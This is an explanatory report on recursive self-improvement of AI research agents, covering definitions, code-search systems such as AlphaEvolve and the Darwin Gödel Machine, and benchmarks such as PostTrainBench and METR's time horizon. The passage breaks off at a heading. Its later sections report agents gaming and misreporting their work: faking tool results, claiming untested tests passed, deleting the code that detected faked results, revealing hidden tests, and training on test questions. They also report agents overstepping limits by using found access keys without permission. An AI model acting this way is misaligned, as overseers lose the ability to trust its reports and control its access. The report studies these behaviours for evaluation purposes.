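# Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents: the evidence so far and the case for international standards

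## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but it was mostly a thought experiment until the companies that train the most capable AI models started using those models in their own research. Experts now disagree about whether RSI has begun, and much of that disagreement is over how to define it.

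In this report, an AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training. In the first stage, called pretraining, a program gives the model an example, measures how wrong its prediction was, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The online explainer *Understanding AI* compares this to a loop in a computer program that runs many times. Developers then reward the model for doing something useful, such as solving a problem correctly, in a second stage called post-training. Both stages require compute, the processing power used to train, test and run models, which is expensive enough that research teams compete for it.

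An agent is a model with tools. It can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again over many steps, without a person typing each instruction. An AI research agent carries out the steps of AI research in this way.

### One project, from question to result

Suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether a model would get better at mathematics by training on corrected versions of its own mistakes.

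Choosing that question is already part of the research, since the team could have spent the month on something else. Next, the team designs the experiment. They choose a model (a small one, to save compute), the problems to give it, an ordinary training method to compare against, and the result that would make them drop the idea. Then they write the code that gathers the wrong answers, corrects them and feeds them back into training. They launch the run on a cluster of chips and watch it, because runs can crash or go wrong without any obvious sign. If the final score is three points higher, they have to work out whether the gain is real or due to luck or test problems leaking into the training data. Finally, they decide whether to use the method in the next big model, at many times the cost. The daily work is duller than this outline suggests. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*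 describes researchers adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing outputs.

Agents now do much of the work in the middle stages of such a project. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI research body, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

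Agents' success varies widely even in the middle steps of the research process. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's internal measurements, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that runs finished models. Coding is supposed to be what agents do best, so the 25% figure is a good reason not to call a whole step "automated".

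The steps at either end look harder. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They arrange AI research as a ladder, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) for the top two rungs.

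The research group Epoch AI has since built a test meant to measure whether agents can come up with research ideas, and it resembles the mathematics project. Human researchers had invented a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking agents that had never seen the method to discover something as good. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

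Agents are also weak at judging when to abandon an approach. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers written by humans. They managed the engineering but did not start over when an approach had obviously failed. The imaginary team needs that judgement when it interprets its three-point gain.

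Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely than the four rungs do, into six categories and over sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective and, more fundamentally, that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

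### What counts as RSI

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in the mid-1960s. He considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

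Good's argument starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it does not cover the stages before that, including today's agents, which beat people at some steps and fail at others. It also assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis in 2010. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes his passage in a catalogue running from Good to the present. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" first appears in that catalogue in a 2007 work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had in mind a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself.

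Current definitions differ mainly in how much human involvement they allow. OpenAI has about the loosest, defining RSI as the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for a process that needs no human intervention. In a June 2026 essay that Cunningham quotes, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* falls somewhere between these, requiring that a system make itself meaningfully more capable and that the improved version then make further improvements.

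Anthropic's situation in October 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks, and that AI's help accounted for most of the speed-up.

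Whether RSI has begun at Anthropic depends on the definition. It has begun under OpenAI's definition, and arguably did so long ago, since people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in September 2026. It has not begun under the AI Security Institute's definition, because people still supervise the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition requires evidence that the improved models went on to produce further improvements, which one measured speed-up doesn't provide.

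Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that the loose version is ordinary. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. He calls this weak recursion, and reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its own successor. He reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. That seems right, but the word "weak" is misleading, because Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains in capability over the coming year or so than any so far.

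In this report, RSI means a loop in which each generation of AI contributes more to the next, whether or not people take part. RSI is fully autonomous when people no longer set research priorities, judge results or approve the next step.

There is no public evidence of fully autonomous RSI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, introduces a taxonomy of RSI-related activity. The paper distinguishes automating parts of AI research, which already happens on a significant scale, from setting a research agenda and designing a successor, which no disclosed system does, though an undisclosed one might. It also finds no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates, the compute that goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated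 ideas.

Other researchers describe recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, begin with systems that revise their own outputs and go on to systems that adapt the software around them, train on data they generate and, increasingly, conduct AI research. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale from researchers in China. People lead development at the lower levels, and towards the top a system improves the way it improves itself. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense", because a system would also have to enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He objects to the top of the scale, but accepts that programs that refine their own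 performance have existed for decades.

The word "self" is also confusing. An agent that writes training code helps produce a different model rather than changing its own parameters, and the company's staff, chips and data also contribute to the improvement. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is supposed to be, and quotes a remark from Chen and colleagues that is more to the point than most definitions. They say that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. In the mathematics project, that signal is a test score. It is much less obvious what signal could show whether the question was worth a month of compute.

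### Feedback loop or better tools?

Toner and colleagues describe two views of what AI companies are doing now. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described. Others see researchers using better tools, and compare the change to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to digital spreadsheets.

The comparison with spreadsheets is imperfect because a spreadsheet keeps doing the same part of an accountant's job, while each new generation of AI models, according to the workshop's findings, takes on research tasks that previously needed a person. If models continue to take on higher-level tasks, their role in research will no longer look like that of an ordinary tool.

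But recent progress may not continue. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of post-training in which a program checks the model's answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This method works well for code and mathematics but not for choosing a hypothesis. Salvaggio argues that getting better at checkable tasks doesn't imply getting better at the other abilities that self-improvement would need. Agents could then improve quickly until they reach the limit of what a program can check, and stall there.

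More data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. Toner and colleagues point to models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that will soon improve. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how long agents take to get from one rung of the ladder to the next, but they concede that evidence from the highest rungs may appear only shortly before full automation.

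### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims about RSI often conflate the share of research work that AI does, the output of that work, the speed of research, and whether that speed keeps rising. The mathematics project, with some invented numbers, shows how much these can differ.

Say the project takes ten weeks without AI: four weeks writing and fixing code, four waiting for training runs, and two choosing, designing and judging. If agents do all the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 0.4 weeks and the whole project takes 6.4.

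AI now writes all of the code, but coding took only 40% of the original time. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's merged code. That figure also measures only the share of code, so we can't infer from it how much faster research has become.

Output, measured as the amount of code per week of coding, has increased tenfold, but more output does not necessarily mean more progress. One employee of an AI company told the CSET workshop that he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments (practice tasks for future models), far more than he could have made himself. That number does not show how much the environments improved the next model.

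The speed of research has risen by much less, 10 divided by 6.4, or about 1.6 times. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how far a faster part speeds up a whole system. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the original work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.4 and *s* at 10, this gives a speed-up of 1.56. If the next generation of agents codes a hundred times faster than people do, the speed-up rises to 1.66, which saves the team about another two and a half days. Even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67, because the training runs and the people still take six weeks. A developer can look for a speed-up more directly by tracking how much compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance in training. If that amount starts falling faster than before, research on training methods has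 sped up, although AI need not be the cause.

In this example the speed rises once and then stops rising. It would keep rising if newer agents shortened the remaining six weeks, perhaps by choosing experiments well enough that the team needs fewer runs. Toner and colleagues describe a future in which AI's boost to productivity grows from about 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, as faster progress clears each bottleneck in turn. In another, automation spreads just as widely but yields too little new science to sustain the growth, and capabilities level off. In a third, people keep discovering that progress requires some new kind of work that AI can't yet do, so research may move very fast with people still at the centre.

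METR's estimate for Anthropic describes the speed of progress. If the speed-up stayed at two, the company would make two years of progress, at the old pace, every calendar year. An intelligence explosion, which would compress years of progress into months or less, requires the speed-up to keep increasing.

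## How do programs that search for better AI methods work?

Programs that search for better code are a good place to look for improvements that build on each other. A language model writes a variation on an existing program, a computer tests it, and the variations that score well become the starting point for more. Researchers have published how several of these systems work, so outsiders can see what each one improved and whether the improvement fed back into the search.

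### Propose, test, keep

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on using one of these systems in mathematics, compares the process to natural selection. A generator (the language model) mutates some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator scores the results. In outline:

```
archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a program from archive, favouring high scores
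    child  = ask the model to change parent, given earlier results
    score  = run the test on child
    if child is worth keeping:
        add child and its score to archive
return the best program in archive
```

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the program trains an image classifier, and the current version gets 86% of images right. The language model receives that code together with an older version that got 80%. It suggests a larger network and a penalty on very large parameters, and writes out the lines to change and their replacements. The system makes the changes, trains the new classifier and records its accuracy. If the change helped, the new version can appear in the prompt for a later proposal.

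Programmers have evolved code like this for decades, but they used to write the mutation rules by hand, which is hard to do well. A language model can suggest changes that a competent programmer might try. The search can work even if many of these suggestions are useless, because ruling out a bad one takes only one test.

It matters that later proposals build on earlier ones. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were worse on both problems they tried.

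### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's version of this algorithm. In the 2025 experiments it used two Gemini models, a fast one that supplied many proposals and a larger one that supplied fewer, better ones. A person marks the lines of code that the system may change and writes the test. The search changes that code but not Gemini's parameters.

One project concerned Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its free processors go to waste because no further job will fit. AlphaEvolve searched for a function that ranks machines for each incoming job. If the job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the winning function scores the machine as

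−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

A higher score is better. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The two ratios have the smallest sum when *c* equals *m*, so they favour machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. An engineer can read and debug a formula this short, which is one reason Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning.

Google's engineers scored candidates in a simulator on past workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. After the function went live, they found that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the function had by then been in production for over a year. Google measured these results itself, but a year in production is better evidence than a benchmark score.

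In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to pick the size, scoring each candidate by its running time on real chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes, and the final test used the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues report that the search replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, although the announcement gives the engineering time as weeks.

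The gains held for new workloads and new matrix shapes, but these are the same jobs under new conditions. There is no reason to expect a rule for dividing matrices to help with anything else. The system's change to a circuit in Google's AI chips was even smaller. It removed some unnecessary bits, and the ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

The amount of computing a search requires depends mostly on the test. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of model outputs and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of outputs, so spending around 100 compute-hours testing each candidate is feasible. At that rate, testing a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours.

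Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool in chip design. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing caches (fast temporary storage), a task that had taken people months, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The update doesn't explain how these gains were measured, so they deserve less weight than the scheduling result. Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, notes that the system became generally available to cloud customers in July 2026.

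The method also works outside Google. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) made kernels for production workloads run 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development time from weeks to hours.

### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to self-improvement because its agent modifies its own code.

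*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so the researchers replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The language model inside it stayed frozen, and only the Python code around the model could change.

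In each round, a separate model reads the log of a task the agent failed and suggests one improvement. The agent makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the copy takes a coding test. The two tests used were SWE-bench (fixing reported problems in real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages), both written by people outside the project. Copies that can still edit code go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

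The rule for picking parents balances success against neglect. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and its chance of selection is proportional to *w*. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets about 0.05, so the weaker agent still has half the stronger one's chance.

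After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used for scoring, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent gained sensible and rather ordinary improvements: a tool for replacing specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

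To test how much of this gain came from self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. It still reached 39% on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the gain needed no recursion. That run cost less than the full system's, at about $10,000, but its progress tapered off early, so more money might not have closed the gap. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the other version, which is a more direct sign that the improved agents had become better at making changes.

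The gains transferred unevenly to other models. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the agent code that the SWE-bench search had found, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% in the original code. On Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini, the best code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as further evidence that the improvements generalise, but that is hard to reconcile with gains of about one point. Both Claude models already did much better with the original code than o3-mini, which scored 14%, so the search may mostly have fixed a mismatch between o3-mini and its tools.

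### Five-minute experiments

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which is much smaller than either of these systems, in March 2026. His announcement, quoted on the website Garry's List, describes about 630 lines of code that run on a single chip. A person writes instructions in a text file, and an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment produces new parameters for the small model but does not change the agent's own model.

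*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop in seven steps. The agent proposes a change, edits the script, trains the model for a fixed time, reads the score, saves the change if the score improved or undoes it if not, logs the result and starts again. Karpathy set the training time at five minutes, which allows about a dozen experiments an hour. He also chose the score, validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on.

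Autoresearch keeps no archive of alternatives. It follows one path and keeps a change only when the score improves. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method that always built on the best agent so far, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% when they kept an archive. Some useful changes improve the score only after a later change builds on them, and a search that accepts only immediate gains will miss them.

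In *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Bansal (2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to the training code in 12 hours and lowered the loss without slowing training. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy drew the much broader conclusion that a swarm of agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has an efficient stand-in such as training a smaller network.

A five-minute training limit makes experiments comparable, but it favours changes that improve results within five minutes on the chip being used. A network that learns slowly would score worse, even if it would end up better with more training. The only way to find out whether a change helps a larger model is to train one, which takes more computation.

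Running the agent itself costs little. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used a similar loop to design models that other AI systems can interpret, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. Its final experiments used about 70 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) in total. Repeating the experiments that used Claude would take three months of a $100 subscription.

Several groups have since extended the idea. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divided the work among agents with different roles and improved all three training recipes it started from, with no human intervention during the search. Rehearse is probably the strongest successor, because its developers also studied how well the agent chooses what to try.

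In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) collected 296 pairs of code changes, each with one change that had improved the score and one that hadn't. They asked a language model to pick the better change without seeing the results. It was right 79.5% of the time, counting only the pairs where its repeated judgements agreed. On a larger set, its judgement became much weaker late in a search, perhaps because the search has already found the obvious improvements by then and the remaining ideas are harder to tell apart.

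Their remedy is to have the agent propose several ideas, compare them using a memory of similar past attempts, and run only the most promising one. Over 4,000 training runs, this gave better final results on a small language model, image classification and time-series forecasting for the same number of runs. This shows that the search method works on several kinds of task, but not that any particular recipe would work in a larger model.

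An agent can make progress without much help of this kind. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) removed the statistical model used to suggest the next experiment and left the agent with a short instruction to reflect on its log. The agent still formed and tested hypotheses, finding, for instance, that layers narrower or wider than 512 units did worse.

### What can go wrong with the score

All of these systems test every proposal, so expensive tests limit how many they can try. Testing one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent on ten tasks first and ran only the top scorers on 200.

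Short tests are noisy, though, and a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep a lucky one. In the Polyglot experiment, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored 14% on both. With 50 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about seven points, so luck could account for the whole drop. AlphaEvolve's engineers held back workloads and matrix shapes for a final check, which helps catch lucky results like this.

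More attempts don't help if the program can raise its score without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they used their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in long sessions sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one log, it listed six tests as passing when none had been run.

To detect faked tool results, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool result. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still fake results, but the check could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, so a search that selected only for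 the top score would have chosen the agent that disabled the check.

Hiding the checking code helps prevent cheating. Zhang and colleagues saw more of it when they left the code visible. In the specialist-agent system, a separate evaluator does the measuring. AlphaEvolve's data-centre project had a stronger safeguard, though few research questions allow one like it. The function only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found suitable for the job, so the worst it can do is rank them badly.

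Even a score that nobody can cheat has to measure the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and working out what the score should reward. The search ran by itself, but the experts still had to judge whether its answers were what they wanted.

### Why the search itself rarely improves

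The pseudocode contains steps that choose a parent, test the child and decide what to keep. In AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and autoresearch, people wrote those steps and the searches did not change them. The search produces a better kernel or training recipe, but the next search uses the same steps.

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are partial exceptions. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its own prompts, and its results got worse when the researchers turned that off. It also works better with stronger models, so a faster Gemini kernel could eventually help if Google uses the saved training time to build a better Gemini. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say these gains take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improved agents write the next changes, but they can't alter the archive or the rule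 for choosing parents.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. People designed that rule too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the self-modification procedure itself editable.

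Search procedures are hard to compare because each one can be scored only after a whole search. Trying 80 variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure at its 2025 price would cost about $1.8 million and take three years if the searches ran one after another. Ji and Ding could test their new procedure because small training runs make such comparisons affordable, but they designed it themselves rather than having an agent design it.

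## How well do agents do AI research in tests?

Google's engineers could check whether a new kernel was faster by timing it. Research ability in general is harder to measure. Test designers have to choose a task that stands in for real research, limit the agent's time and compute, find people to compare it with, and decide how to score the result. Any of these choices can change the score as much as switching to a better model.

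METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early test of how well agents do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning engineering problems that agents and human experts tackled under time limits, with a program scoring the solutions. The human scores provided a baseline, because a raw score on an unfamiliar engineering problem means very little. METR chose the problems and the measures of success in advance, so RE-Bench covered only the middle of a research project, the coding and experimenting. Most of its successors have the same limit. *ARE-bench* (2026) uses researchers' real sessions and workspaces to get closer to ordinary research.

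### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can do post-training. The agent gets a small pretrained model (the base model), one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. It can use the internet, but it gets no starter code or training data. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and the use of software tools.

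In one test run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a small Google model to write Python functions, which the model initially could not do at all. The agent collected about 203,000 examples and started training. The progress bar showed that this would take nearly 15 hours, but training continued for almost six hours before it timed out. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and got the model to a score of 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

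To combine the benchmarks, Rank and colleagues weight each one in proportion to

1 / (score of the official model − score of the base model),

where the official model is the version that the developer's own staff post-trained. A benchmark gets more weight if ordinary post-training improves it less. One point on AIME, a mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as one point on the tool-use benchmark.

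The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% on this scale, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about six months earlier, scored 9.9%.

The comparison with 7.5% overstates the agents' gains, though, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and removed the chat formatting, the base models scored 18.1% with no training. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from tool use, where the models it trained scored 75.9% and the base models 1.7%. On the other six benchmarks, its models were at most three points better than the base models with examples, and sometimes worse. Opus 4.6, the winning agent, mostly taught its models to answer in the right format, but GPT-5.2 did more than that on school mathematics,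 where it added about 11 points.

Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single benchmark. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, the agent only had to improve that score, while Google was training a general assistant.

The software around the model also makes a big difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. Several groups have since designed better software for this task. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one such system, ANDES, which diagnoses the trained model's weaknesses to decide what data to generate next. GLM-4.7 scored 31.9% with ANDES in May, according to Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The same model had scored 7.5% in the original paper, no better than the base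 models scored without further training. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) lists a score of 36.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in August.

These later figures are secondhand, and Wizwand gives the official models 44.8% rather than 51.1%, so numbers from different sites aren't directly comparable. Even so, the scores have clearly risen. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) runs it with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

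RSI-Dojo goes beyond better software by generating post-training tasks for models to learn from. If this works, PostTrainBench will become a less informative test, since agents will have practised for it. Success would also be a small, literal case of RSI, because models would be learning to train models.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic runs a simpler test on each model it releases. The model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model while keeping the program's results correct. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

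The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up on the same task in eleven months is strong evidence that the models got better at optimising code. The 52-fold figure is much less informative on its own, because, as Anthropic warns, it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and shouldn't be read as a real-world training speed-up. Code that keeps a chip idle most of the time can become many times faster, but this is rarely possible once professionals have optimised the code. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's improved kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

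The human comparison stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week. The test also leaves out deciding beforehand whether the code is worth speeding up, and deciding afterwards whether a method that works on a small model is worth trying on a large one.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A score of 23% on PostTrainBench is hard to compare with a 52-fold speed-up. METR's time horizon measures models on a common scale, the length of the tasks they can do.

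METR first has skilled people do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. An AI model then attempts the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

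chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1. It would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon would be one hour.

The hours are the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that they do not measure how long the model runs. Anthropic blurs the two when it writes that, according to METR, Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. That figure is also a lower bound, because METR's tasks were too short to measure the model properly.

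In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with a larger set of tasks, and estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The previous version's estimate was 165 days. The changes to the tasks and to METR's testing software also shifted the estimates for individual models, though the models themselves were the same. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55%.

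The human times are another source of error. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. For tasks that nobody finished, it estimates a time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people could more than double or halve them.

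So the trend is more trustworthy than any individual model's figure, but it could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether METR did this.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

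### What to do with an agent that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found what looks like a much more serious problem. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

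METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure. If it excludes the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours.

It isn't obvious which of these is right. Counting the tasks where Sol took a shortcut as failures probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of them honestly, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Throwing them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.

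METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

More cheating makes scores harder to compare, but it does not necessarily mean that a model is worse overall, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects the rate. Rank and colleagues saw agents train on the test questions, download a model that someone else had post-trained, and use access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An AI judge looked for the first two, and the researchers gave any run it caught the base model's score. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but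 like METR's usual rule, it records zero progress for an agent that might have made some without cheating.

### Longer tasks and judgement

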